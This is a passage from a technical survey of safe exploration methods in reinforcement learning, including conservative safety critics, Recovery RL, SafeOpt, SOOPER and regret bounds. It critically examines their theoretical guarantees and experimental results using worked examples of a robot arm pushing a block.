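Theorem 1 in the CSC paper gives an upper bound on the accident probability after every update. With probability at least 1 − ω,

accident probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ ÷ (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × A ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error in measuring the last accident rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and δ is the KL cap. A is the largest expected *advantage*, meaning the most that taking the new policy's action instead of the old policy's changes the expected accident probability in any state. As expected, more data, a more pessimistic critic and smaller updates all lower the bound.

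The published settings give a very different picture. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is

0.1414 × 0.99 × A ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 1,400 × A

If the update raises the accident probability in the worst state by one percentage point, A is 0.01 and the term is 14. Probabilities never exceed 1, so a bound of 14 is uninformative. To keep this term below the limit of 0.03, A would have to be below about 0.00002. These figures are calculations from the paper's formulas, not results that Bharadhwaj and colleagues report.

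The critic's overestimate enters with a minus sign, so a large enough Δ could in principle cancel the term. The proof works out how large it has to be. Since nobody knows A before the update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use 2 as the highest possible value, and the condition for staying under χ becomes

Δ > 2 × √(2δ) × γ ÷ (1 − γ) + (1 − γ) × ζ

At the published settings, the right-hand side is at least 28, but the critic's output is capped at 1, so it can't overestimate anything by that much. A probability can change by at most 1, so A could be 1 instead of 2, but the critic would still have to overestimate by 14.

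Much smaller updates would satisfy the condition. With an average overestimate of 0.05, the KL cap would have to be about 0.00000003. The arm could then change its average speed by only 0.00025 cm per second in each update, so it would need over 500 times as many updates for the same change in behaviour. A smaller γ would help too, but at γ = 0.9 the required overestimate is still about 2.5, and the learner would almost ignore anything more than a few dozen steps ahead.

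The proof also assumes that every action the arm takes has passed the filter, which is false whenever 100 draws produce no acceptable action. Its central inequality comes from earlier work on discounted costs, so strictly speaking the theorem limits only a discounted accident probability. Measurement error is also large. If the true accident rate is 3%, the rate in a batch of 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, more than half the limit.

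A bound above 1 is compatible with any accident rate, including a very low one, so none of this shows that CSC is dangerous. But evidence that CSC keeps learners safe has to come from experiments, and a designer can't rely on the theorem when choosing χ for a real robot.

### What happened in simulation

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks. Besides pushing the upright block, the arm had to push a block without letting it leave a marked area. A simple point-shaped robot and a simulated car each had to cross a space with traps. A four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. Walking was so hard to learn that every method started from a controller that could already stand.

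They compared CSC with four other learners:

- an ordinary learner with no safety measures
- the same learner with a penalty of 10 points for each accident
- constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method that also limits both the cost and the size of each update
- a method with 20 safety critics, which treats disagreement between them as a sign of danger

Each result averages four runs with different random seeds. The accident limit was 0.03 in the main comparison, though the caption to the full results in the appendix gives 0.05.

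CSC reduced the accident rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and its task reward was similar or better. CPO and the 20-critic method also got close to zero accidents eventually, but CSC got there much earlier. The early drop matters for safe exploration because most of a learner's accidents usually happen near the start.

The start of training is also when CSC is least reliable. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold then, when the critic's predictions are still wrong and the arm often has to take an action that fails the filter. Even with a limit of zero, the arm had quite a few accidents at first. The average rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. A learner that has accidents in 20% of those episodes would topple 100 blocks, whereas a limit of 3% would allow about 15.

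In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues started each method with 1,000 records that they had labelled safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. All the methods then had fewer accidents, and CSC improved the most.

These results are better evidence for CSC as a whole than for its overestimating critic. The comparison with the 20-critic method comes closest to testing the critic, but that method also differs from CSC in other ways. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) tested the critic more directly on two simple control problems where the safe states are known. They trained critics on the same randomly collected data and checked how well each one ranked unsafe states above safe ones. CSC's training rule consistently did worse than the same kind of rule without the added caution.

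Overestimating every risk by the same amount would not change a critic's result on this test, because the ranking would stay the same. The added term must therefore have distorted the ranking as well as raising the scores. But Chen and colleagues tested only the training rules, on data from a random policy. In CSC the data come from the learner's own policy, which changes slowly, so the critic may do better there.

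### Moving the accidents to an earlier stage

Two other methods from 2020 also use safety critics, but train them before the learner starts on the real task. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. The learner first practises where accidents are tolerable, for example in simulation or with a slow-moving robot. It then moves to a harder task, where it uses the critic to reject risky actions from the start.

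During practice, the learner picks actions just below the threshold, because it learns the most from them about where danger begins. Srinivasan and colleagues also train the critic mainly on recent attempts. If the data include attempts by a reckless early policy, the critic can judge a careful push dangerous merely because a reckless one came after it.

In simulation, a four-legged robot called Minitaur practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of attempts, roughly a third as often as a learner without a critic. On a two-dimensional course with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the fall rate was about 1%. With the critic, a simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but it was overcautious and did worse at the task than the unconstrained learner.

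These rates leave out accidents during practice. Minitaur's practice lasted 500,000 steps, as long as the training that followed. Leaving them out is fine if the practice is in simulation and the simulator is accurate. Srinivasan and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by raising the friction under Minitaur's feet by 25% after practice, and the method still worked. A similar change could topple the upright block.

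SQRL's critic discounts future accidents by a factor of 0.7 per step, so its threshold of 0.1 doesn't limit the probability of an accident to 10%. The filter rejects an action if an accident is certain in six steps (a score of 0.12) but allows it if the accident is seven steps away (0.08). This works only if the robot can still avoid the accident with six steps left. CSC's discount factor of 0.99 gives much earlier warning, since a certain accident seven steps away still scores 0.93.

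SQRL has a theorem too, which says that every policy during training on the new task stays within the threshold. It requires four assumptions:

- The critic is perfect after practice.
- The practice data cover every state and action that the learner meets later.
- A safe action is always available.
- Any action that can lead directly to an accident does so with a probability above the threshold.

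The last assumption rules out rare accidents. A push that topples the block one time in 100 violates it when the threshold is 0.1. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet these assumptions.

### Handing control to a second policy

Rejecting an action helps only if the policy can propose a better one. If the block is already tilting and the arm's policy has learned only to push forwards, 100 sampled actions may all be unsafe. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains two policies. The *task policy* is trained to maximize reward without regard to safety. The *recovery policy* is trained only to reduce the risk that the critic predicts, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose predicted risk is above the threshold.

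The task policy may propose a fast push, only for the recovery policy to steady the block instead. If the records showed only the steadying move, the task policy would never learn the result of proposing fast pushes and might keep proposing them. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome as if the fast push had caused it, so the task policy learns that proposing such a push gains nothing in that situation. Without this relabelling, the learner rarely succeeded at the task.

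The critic and the recovery policy start with examples of accidents that people have arranged. In one simulated task, an arm has to pull a red block out from among others without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. The starting data contain 20,000 steps, 363 of which show a violation, but the method still worked well with only 1,000 steps. Collecting such data on a real robot would cause real violations, but people could choose a safe time and place for them.

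Thananjeyan and colleagues measure the ratio of successes to violations during the training that follows. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. On a real surgical research robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, its ratio was three times better. The simulated comparisons included SQRL, which used the same critic and starting data. However, the team tuned the critic's discount factor and threshold for Recovery RL and then reused them for the other methods, which may have given Recovery RL an advantage.

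*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) later tested Recovery RL on its own tasks but didn't get a reasonably high reward with the settings it used. On one task, though, there were few violations after about 400 episodes.

| | CSC | SQRL | Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the critic first learns about accidents | The task itself | Practice on an easier task | Data from arranged accidents |
| What replaces a risky action | Another draw from the same policy | Another draw from the same policy | An action from the recovery policy |
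| Threshold | 0.0002 at a recent accident rate of 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.35, depending on the task |
| Discount factor for accidents | 0.99 | 0.7 in most tasks | 0.5 to 0.85 |
| Formal guarantee | Too weak to be useful at the published settings | Only with a perfect critic | None |

It isn't clear which of the three is safest. Bharadhwaj and colleagues didn't compare CSC with SQRL or Recovery RL, and a fair comparison would have to count the accidents those two methods have before the real task begins.

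### Seeing the danger too late

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. In the task with the red block, it was in control for at least 95% of them. In those cases the critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the accident. On the real robot, the recovery policy was in control for none of the violations, so the critic had failed to predict any of them.

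They find the first result encouraging, because a robot that notices danger could call a person for help, but that depends on how much time is left. As they point out, violations also happen with the recovery policy in control when the critic raises the alarm too late. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) found this with a similar method on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where every mistake happened after a late switch to the safety policy. The number of mistakes also varied greatly with the earlier training. One safety policy led to none in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

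A recovery policy can also become outdated as the task policy improves. In a racing simulator, Chen and colleagues gave a learner a fixed recovery policy that braked and steered towards the centre of the track. At first the car completed close to 80% of a lap, compared with about 5% without it. But as the learner drove faster, the same braking and steering made the car lose grip and spin, and it completed less of the lap than before. A recovery policy that kept learning made smoother recoveries.

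### Better predictors since 2020

Later researchers have kept the cautious critic but changed how it learns. The rule that did best in Chen and colleagues' test predicts the smallest future safety margin instead of adding up accidents. For the block, the margin could be the number of degrees between its tilt and its balance point. A push that tilts the block to within two degrees of falling then counts as a close call, even if the block stays up. The rule ranked safe and unsafe states almost perfectly on both control problems, but it had more information than the other rules because it needs a measurement of the distance from danger at every step.

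*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano and Min, 2024) deals with a more basic problem. Discounting distorts the accident probability, but without it the consistency rule for training a critic can have more than one solution. If the block stands still and the arm does nothing, for example, the rule requires only that the risk now equal the risk at the next step, which is true whether both are 0 or both are 0.5. Castellano and Min treat safety as a yes-or-no property in a world without randomness, and prove that every solution, apart from one spurious one, then describes a region in which the learner can stay safe forever. This doesn't help designers who want to allow a 3% accident rate, because a yes-or-no property can't represent a rate.

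Another problem is that accidents become rare in the data once training goes well, and the critic starts to forget them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe experiences separately and trains on a fixed mixture of the two. It also trains several critics and gives most weight to the pessimistic ones. Both measures make the critic more cautious, but they probably also make its scores less accurate as probabilities. If half of the training examples are unsafe but only 1% of real situations are, the critic will tend to overstate the risk.

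*EigenSafe* (2025) argues that the scores of learned safety critics in general often don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe, which leads to inconsistent judgements and often to too much caution. If a designer chooses χ = 0.03, a critic's score of 0.03 may correspond to a true risk of 0.1% or of 10%, and the designer can only find out by counting accidents.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make the prediction problem easier. CSC's critic has to predict accidents under a policy that changes with every update. Their method, SOOPER, assumes that the designers already have a safe but unambitious fallback policy, and its critic predicts the cost of switching to that policy. The learner may take its own action only if

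cost so far + cautious estimate of the cost if the fallback takes over after this action < cost limit

The fallback takes over if the cautious estimate of the accident probability exceeds the limit. With a limit of 3%, the arm may try a fast push if the estimated chance that the fallback would then topple the block is 2%, but not if it is 5%. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the world works, so it falls as data accumulate, and the arm can try more actions.

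Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner stays within its limit on expected cost in every episode. The proof assumes, among other things, that the uncertainty estimates for the learner's model are correct. In the experiments, SOOPER estimates this uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, so the estimate may be too low if the networks all make the same error. Still, SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training in all the simulated tasks.

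It also did so on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of its fallback policy, which came from a simulator. CSC had no fallback policy and had to learn what was dangerous from its own accidents.

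## Learning with no accidents at all, and what it requires

An accident limit of 3% may be fine when the accidents are toppled blocks, but Wagner and colleagues argue that such a limit makes no sense for a robot that works near people, where any accident could be a catastrophe. In their view, a positive limit confuses what the designers want with a setting that researchers adjust until their algorithm works. A typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, the current version of Safety Gym, is 25, and we can infer little from that number about how much harm anybody would accept.

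When existing methods were trained with a limit of 15 instead of zero, the learners became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, they earned somewhat more but were again clearly less safe. The extra reward from a loose limit may therefore not be worth the loss of safety. This is a reason to choose the limit carefully, but it doesn't show that the limit should always be zero.

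A limit of zero also causes technical problems. An adjustable fine falls only when the accident rate is below the limit. No rate is below zero, so the fine can never fall, and the result depends heavily on where it starts. Other methods put so much weight on removing accidents that the agent stops doing the task. Suppose a half-trained arm topples most of the blocks it touches. It can reduce accidents fastest by not touching blocks, but then it never learns to push them gently. Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, estimates how much a small policy change could reduce accidents and requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of that reduction, which was 75% in the main experiments. Within that requirement, it uses the update to improve the reward.

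On three of seven simulated tasks, the final policies completed 98% to 100% of episodes without a violation. On the other four, they completed only 66% to 79%. An older method, CPO, was safer on the two tasks that involved reaching a goal (86% and 82%), but its reward there was negative. The experiments did not limit the number of accidents during training, and the final policies still had some.

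Reaching zero accidents during training is even harder, because a learner that can learn about danger only from its own accidents must have some. No amount of testing can confirm that the accident rate is exactly zero. Zero is a sensible goal where accidents are catastrophic, but a learner can pursue it during training only if someone gives it knowledge about danger in advance.

### Growing a set of safe settings

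SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts from at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe and explores outwards from there. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended it to several safety requirements at once and used it to tune a quadrotor drone's controller.

Suppose the arm can adjust only the speed of its push, and engineers know that 2 cm per second is safe. After each push, the arm measures its margin, meaning how many more degrees the block could have tilted before reaching its balance point. The measurements are noisy, so the learner keeps a *confidence band*, which gives the lowest and highest plausible margin at every speed. The engineers also know that the margin changes by at most 5 degrees for each extra centimetre per second. By Turchetta and colleagues' rule for unvisited states, applied to the bottom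 of the band, a new speed then counts as safe if

lowest plausible margin at a safe speed − 5 × difference in speed ≥ 0

Starting from 2 cm per second, the first three tests might go like this:

| Speed tested (cm per second) | Plausible margin (degrees) | Speeds that now count as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 to 24 | up to 5.2 |
| 5.2 | 5 to 11 | up to 6.2 |
| 6.2 | 2 to 6 | up to 6.6 |

Each step is shorter than the last because the bottom of the band gets closer to zero. If the block really topples at 7.2 cm per second, the arm's speed increases gradually towards that value and stops slightly below it, where the remaining margin is too small to distinguish from noise.

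Among the safe speeds, SafeOpt considers only those that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set, and it tests the one with the widest band. This can still waste tests. If the arm can also adjust the height of its push, SafeOpt will explore very low pushes even after the data show that they are worse. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes this weakness and proposes a method that expands the safe set only in directions where the best setting could lie.

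The learner also can't jump over a dangerous region. If speeds between 7.2 and 9 cm per second topple the block but a quick tap at 10 is safe and works better, the arm will never try it. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore guarantee only the best setting that the learner can reach through other safe ones.

Their theorem also guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ω, every setting the learner tests is safe. This requires the band, which is the current estimate plus or minus β standard deviations, to contain the true margin at all speeds and after all tests. The formula for how large β must be requires an upper limit on how irregular, in a technical sense, the unknown function is. Engineers can rarely work out this limit for a real machine.

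Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of uses a rule of thumb instead, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4. This voids the guarantee. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with β = 2, 2,862 of the runs (29%) tested at least one unsafe setting. The result comes from one function, and a large part of its range was unsafe, so other problems may be easier. But a user can't tune β by trial and error without risking accidents.

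Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends only on a known limit on how fast the function can change, like the 5 degrees in the example. This limit is easier to interpret, but learners can't safely estimate it from scratch, because the tests needed to estimate it would themselves have to be safe.

A later variant, *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), still needs a safe starting point and a limit of this kind. It also keeps SafeOpt's rule that the safe set never shrinks, so any setting the learner wrongly judges safe early on stays in the set.

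### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

SafeOpt works for a handful of adjustable numbers. A learner that chooses an action in every state has far more to learn, and it needs some way to try promising actions without trying dangerous ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, do this by treating uncertainty about reward and uncertainty about cost in opposite ways. For each action in each state, the learner calculates

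optimistic reward = average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

pessimistic cost = average cost so far + surcharge for uncertainty

The additions to the reward and cost estimates both shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries. The learner then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. An untried action is attractive because it might bring a high reward, but the learner may use it only as often as the limit would allow if the action turned out badly.

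At the start everything is uncertain, so every policy may fail the test. The method therefore requires a *strictly safe policy*, one that the designers know is below the limit by some margin. Suppose the limit is 3% and a known slow push topples 1% of blocks. The arm repeats the slow push until its pessimistic estimate for that push falls below 2%, halfway between the two figures. It starts to mix in other pushes only after that.

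This can take a very long time. In the simplest possible case, with one decision per episode, two kinds of push, a million planned episodes and a guarantee error of 0.05, Liu and colleagues' formulas require the arm to make about 811,000 slow pushes before it may try a fast one. After that, it tries the fast push in about one episode in 900. Bounds that account for how rare accidents are would require far fewer pushes.

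Those 811,000 slow pushes also topple about 8,100 blocks. Liu and colleagues' "zero constraint violation" means that the policy's expected cost does not exceed the limit in any episode, though accidents can still happen. The limit must be positive, because a strictly safe policy needs an expected cost below it and costs can't be negative. A designer who shares Wagner and colleagues' view that no accident is acceptable can't use this method.

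Given a strictly safe policy, the learner has a bound on its regret, the total shortfall in reward, that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. For a run 100 times as long, the bound is about 10 times as large in total and a tenth as large per episode. The bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the limit and the safe policy's accident rate. With a 3% limit, a known policy that topples 2.9% of blocks gives a bound 20 times as large as one that topples 1%.

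If the designers know that a strictly safe policy exists but not what it is, Liu and colleagues can no longer guarantee zero violation. Their second algorithm instead keeps the total excess over the limit below a constant, however long training lasts.

### Learning beyond a cautious policy

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, applies the same combination of optimism and pessimism to robots. It switches to a fallback policy, called the prior policy, when the estimated cost gets too high. The prior policy can come from a simulator if the designers know how wrong the simulator might be, or from recorded data if training penalises the policy for entering situations that the data don't cover.

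The fallback must keep the expected cost within the limit in every version of the world that the designers consider possible. Wherever it takes over, it must also incur no more cost than the best policy would from there. This second condition is demanding because a learner may hand over in a situation that the fallback has never encountered. Chen and colleagues found in their racing simulator that a fixed braking routine that works at low speed can make a fast car spin.

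Between real episodes, the learner practises in a model built from its data. It can try anything there, because an accident in the model harms nobody. A practice episode ends as soon as the fallback would have taken over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have gone on to earn. It therefore prefers a policy that doesn't need the fallback only if that policy earns more.

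The learner also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain. Without the bonus, it might never leave the policies it has already shown to be safe. Suppose the best route for a car runs past an obstacle, but the learner can't prove the route safe without more data on the car's steering. Driving a few curves elsewhere could provide that data, and the bonus rewards this even though the curves are otherwise uninteresting.

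Wendl and colleagues prove a guarantee on expected cost that holds with probability at least 1 − ω. They also prove that regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes times the 3.5th power of a measure of how much there is to learn about the dynamics. This bound is sublinear only if the measure grows more slowly than the seventh root of the number of episodes, as it does for very smooth dynamics.

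The safety theorem requires a very large penalty for uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state described by six numbers, random noise of 0.1 in each, a maximum cost of 1 and a band of two standard deviations, the paper's formula adds about 6,800 to the cost at each step for every unit of uncertainty about the next state. To keep the total below 0.03, the learner would have to predict the next state to within about 0.00000004, which would take trillions of observations because the noise has to be averaged out. A limit of 25 would still require about seven million. Until the learner has that much data, the fallback stays in control, which is safe but teaches the learner little about better policies. The learner in the experiments improved much faster, so its penalty was presumably much smaller than the one the proof covers.

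The experiments are therefore the better evidence. In five simulated tasks, SOOPER and three other methods started from the same fallback, which was trained with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task and did about as well as, or better than, any other method that did so. Wendl and colleagues measured cost as an average over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit.

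SOOPER also stayed within its limit when it controlled a swinging pole from small greyscale camera images, and when its fallback came from two million recorded steps in Safety Gym. As with SQRL's practice runs, the second result doesn't count any accidents that happened while those steps were being recorded.

The test on the real race car was harder than the simulations in one respect, because the learner's model had to account for delays in both the steering and the position measurements while the controller acted 60 times a second. The car still kept within its cost limit. Five runs on one track show that the method can work on real hardware, but they aren't enough to show that violations are rare.

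### Exploring first, stopping in time, or reaching a goal

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same research group, separates learning what is safe from learning the task. The learner first spends a fixed number of episodes seeking only situations its model is uncertain about, using policies from a set it can already prove safe. This set grows as the model improves. The learner then pursues reward within the enlarged set.

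ActSafe also comes with a proof that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the limit. However, the bound on the number of exploration episodes needed for a nearly optimal policy contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. SOOPER avoids a separate exploration stage, so it can also limit how badly the learner performs during training.

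On two small simulated tasks, ActSafe had no accidents during ten episodes of exploration, while the same method without pessimism did. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the unsafe methods. For tasks with camera images, however, As and colleagues first let the learner collect 200,000 steps of data without penalising accidents. They consider safety from the start impractical for a neural network with random initial weights and no other knowledge. This warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, but learners usually have the most accidents in this period.

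If no safe policy is available, designers can give the learner an emergency stop. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call their method MASE. At each step, the learner may take only actions whose pessimistic cost is within the current allowance. If no action qualifies, it stops and starts again from the beginning. It also receives a penalty for the action that led it there:

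penalty = constant ÷ smallest uncertainty among the available actions

With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 if the smallest uncertainty is 0.5, and 100 if it is 0.01. Early in training, many stops are false alarms, so the penalty is small. The learner recalculates the penalties in its stored data as its estimates improve.

In two Safety Gym tasks, MASE kept every training episode within the safety limit, while each of the four methods it was compared with sometimes exceeded it. The limit was 20, so an episode with up to 20 unsafe steps still counted as safe. After training, MASE earned less reward than the other methods, probably because its frequent stops kept it from exploring.

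Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning using Entropy Regularizer*, limit the accident probability directly. Their learner has to reach a goal, and the probability that it enters an unsafe state on the way must not exceed p, which plays the same role as χ. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy stays within this limit, where the designers choose δ.

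The learner needs a known low-risk action at least in every state through which it could enter danger. The risk of that action can be at most p divided by the maximum number of steps in an episode, which for the block is 0.03 ÷ 500 = 0.00006 per step. Even if the action carries no risk, the starting policy must choose it at least 99.994% of the time, leaving at most 0.006% for trying other actions.

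Mazumdar and colleagues' first algorithm tends to jump between very different policies from one episode to the next. Their second adds a reward for spreading choices over several actions, which makes the changes smoother. It also avoids a problem in Liu and colleagues' bound, where the regret gets much worse if the starting policy is close to the limit. Mazumdar and colleagues tested both algorithms on an example with five states and p = 0.5. The best policy in that example has an accident in about half of all episodes, so the test shows that the method can respect a limit but provides little evidence about strict limits.

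### When an assumption is false

None of these methods gets its guarantee from learning alone:

| Method | Known safe policy | Smoothness | Known dynamics | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | At least one safe setting | Yes | No; it tests settings directly | No |
| Liu and colleagues' first algorithm | Yes, with room to spare | No, but only a limited number of states | No; it learns them | No |
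| ActSafe | At least one | Yes | No, but it must know how wrong its model could be | No |
| SOOPER | Yes, safe in every plausible world | Yes | No, but it must know how wrong its model could be | No |
| MASE | No | The cost must follow a pattern with a known margin of error | No | Yes |
| Mazumdar and colleagues' algorithms | A low-risk action wherever danger is near | No, but only a limited number of states | No, but it must know the maximum episode length | No |

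Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method that achieves zero violation when the learner is given the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to its actions, and has to learn only the rewards and costs. An error in those dynamics would have the same effect as the wrong friction in a simulator, and the learner would not correct it because it treats them as known.

A false belief about the safe policy is especially dangerous because these methods rely on that policy most when things go wrong. Suppose the slow push topples 5% of blocks instead of 1%. Liu and colleagues' learner repeats the slow push until the pessimistic estimate falls below 2%, which will almost certainly never happen, so it continues throughout training. In 1,000 episodes it topples about 50 blocks, when the limit allows 30. SOOPER would behave similarly. The more cost it observed, the sooner it would hand control to the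 fallback that was causing the cost.

If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the first accident can come without warning, as it did on the rubber mat. This can happen even without a sudden jump, if the margin shrinks faster than assumed. In the SafeOpt example, if the true margin is 8 degrees at 5.2 cm per second and then shrinks twice as fast as assumed, the block falls at any speed above 6. The arm has just judged speeds up to 6.2 safe, and it topples the block on its next test.

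A learner that underestimates its uncertainty fails in much the same way. SafeOpt failed like this in 29% of runs when its confidence band was too narrow. Such underestimation is hard to rule out with neural networks. The camera version of ActSafe has the same weakness as SOOPER, since its networks may all share an error.

An emergency stop must work immediately and from every state. Somebody can lift the arm away from a block in time if the push is slow. But a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 metres each second before it starts to brake, and stopping in traffic can itself cause a crash. Wendl and colleagues object that MASE's stop in effect allows the learner to halt time. A stop that fails once in 100 uses would cause about 10 accidents in 1,000 uses, and a cautious learner uses it most at the beginning of training.

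The easiest assumption to check is that a known policy is safe, because engineers can run the policy and count accidents before any learning starts. To check a limit on smoothness by running the system, they would have to visit the states where the limit might not hold. A safe policy is therefore usually the best basis for a guarantee, provided that the engineers test it on the real machine and in the situations where it will have to take over.

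Even if every assumption holds, a promise of zero violations can still fail with probability up to ω, the guarantee error. If a company trains 100 robots independently with ω = 0.01, the chance that the promise fails for at least one of them could be as high as 63%. In the example with 811,000 slow pushes, reducing ω from 0.05 to one in a million would require only about 50% more pushes.

But ω covers only the chance of misleading data, not the chance that an assumption is false. If the engineers are 95% sure that their fallback is safe, there could still be a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, even with ω at one in a million.

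## Counting accidents over the whole of training

An arm that topples a block in 3% of episodes, the most its limit allows, topples about 30 blocks in 1,000 episodes and about 30,000 in a million. A limit on each episode therefore limits the total damage only if the designers also limit the length of training. Theorists who want to bound the total study how it grows as training continues.

### Accidents and excess accidents

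*Cumulative accidents* are all the accidents from the start of training to a given point. Their expected number is the sum of the accident probabilities of the policies that the learner has used, one for each episode. *Violation regret* counts only the part above the limit:

violation regret = sum over episodes of (accident probability − χ)

If the limit is 3% and the arm topples exactly 3% of blocks, its violation regret stays at zero however long it trains, but its cumulative accidents keep growing. Papers don't always distinguish the two totals. For example, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the regret symbol for a total that includes every failure.

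Either total can grow in several ways:

- **Linear growth** means that a run twice as long has twice as many accidents. The average rate never falls.
- **Sublinear growth** means that the average rate per episode falls towards zero. If the total grows with the square root of the number of episodes, a run 100 times as long has ten times as many accidents.
- **Finite growth** means that the total stays below some ceiling, however long training lasts.
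- **Zero growth** means that the total never rises at all.

A sublinear total can still include episodes in which an accident is certain. Suppose the arm always topples the block in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later episode whose number is a square, and never topples it otherwise. The total grows as the square root of the number of episodes, so it is only 1,000 after a million episodes, but the policy the arm follows in the millionth episode always fails.

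Zero growth is much easier to achieve for violation regret than for accidents. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) gives the example of a Mars rover that knows how it moves but not how hazardous each place is. The rover also has a baseline policy known to be safe. In the first round, it follows only the baseline. In each later round, it follows the baseline for a fixed number of steps, then follows a learned policy for longer than in the round before. After 100 rounds, the rover has spent about 2% of its time on the baseline.

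The designers choose δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the rover uses keeps its long-run average cost within the limit. The shortfall in reward grows roughly with the 3/4 power of time, so a run 16 times as long has about eight times the total shortfall and half the shortfall per step. But if the limit allows the rover to spend 1% of its time in hazardous places, the number of steps it spends there can still grow in proportion to the length of the run.

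### A limit that tightens during training

To make the number of accidents itself sublinear, designers can lower the limit as training goes on. One simple schedule sets the limit in episode t to

χ_t = 1/√t

A limit of 1/√n on the probability of an accident in episode n allows 10% in episode 100, 1% in episode 10,000 and 0.1% in episode one million. Over the first n episodes, it allows an expected total of about 2√n − 1.5 accidents. The table compares this schedule with a constant limit of 3% and with a rule that uses the lower of the two limits in each episode.

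| Limit per episode | Accidents allowed after 1,000 episodes | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.03 | 30 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1/√t | 62 | 199 | 2,000 |
| The lower of the two | 30 | 167 | 1,970 |

The schedule is looser than the constant limit for the first 1,111 episodes, and it allows more accidents in total until about episode 4,300. A laboratory that plans only 1,000 episodes would allow twice as many accidents by switching to the schedule. Using the lower of the two limits avoids this, but a learner without prior knowledge may be unable to meet a 3% limit at the start. CSC, the method with the cautious accident predictor, needed about 500 episodes to get below its limit. Over 500 episodes, the schedule allows 43 accidents and the constant limit allows 15.

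The word "sublinear" also doesn't specify the size of the total. A limit of 0.5/√t halves every figure in the second row, and a limit of 5/√t makes the later figures about five times as large, but all three totals grow with the square root of t.

Designers could specify a much stricter schedule. A limit of 1/t allows about 14 accidents in a million episodes, and a limit of 1/t² allows fewer than two, however long training lasts. But the learner cannot tell from its own record whether it is meeting such a limit. In episode 1,000, a limit of 1/t² is one in a million, and by the rule of three it takes three million accident-free episodes to show that a policy meets it. A limit of 1/√t in the same episode is about 3.2%, and showing that a policy meets it takes about 95 accident-free episodes.

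### The square-root bound for CSC

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a schedule of this kind in their Theorem 3. If χ_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the theorem states that the total number of accidents grows no faster than

√(number of states × number of actions × number of steps so far)

The proof starts from their Theorem 1, which bounds the accident probability after each update, and adds up that bound over all episodes. For episode t, the bound is

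χ_t + measurement error + leftover

The limits χ_t add up to a square root because the designers chose them to. The measurement error shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried each action in each state, so these errors also add up to a square root. (In Theorem 1 the error shrinks faster, but the slower rate used in this proof is the usual one for averages.) The designers therefore impose the falling accident rate, and the theorem doesn't show that CSC would discover one by itself.

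The leftover is the part of the bound that comes from changing the policy, minus what the critic's overestimate of risk cancels. The proof drops this term from one line to the next. The bound still follows if the leftovers add up to zero or less, but not otherwise.

The condition that Bharadhwaj and colleagues attach to Theorem 1 would rule out a positive leftover, but no critic can meet it at the published settings. A smaller overestimate than the condition requires is enough when an update has little effect on the risk, but the proof can't assume that the effect is small.

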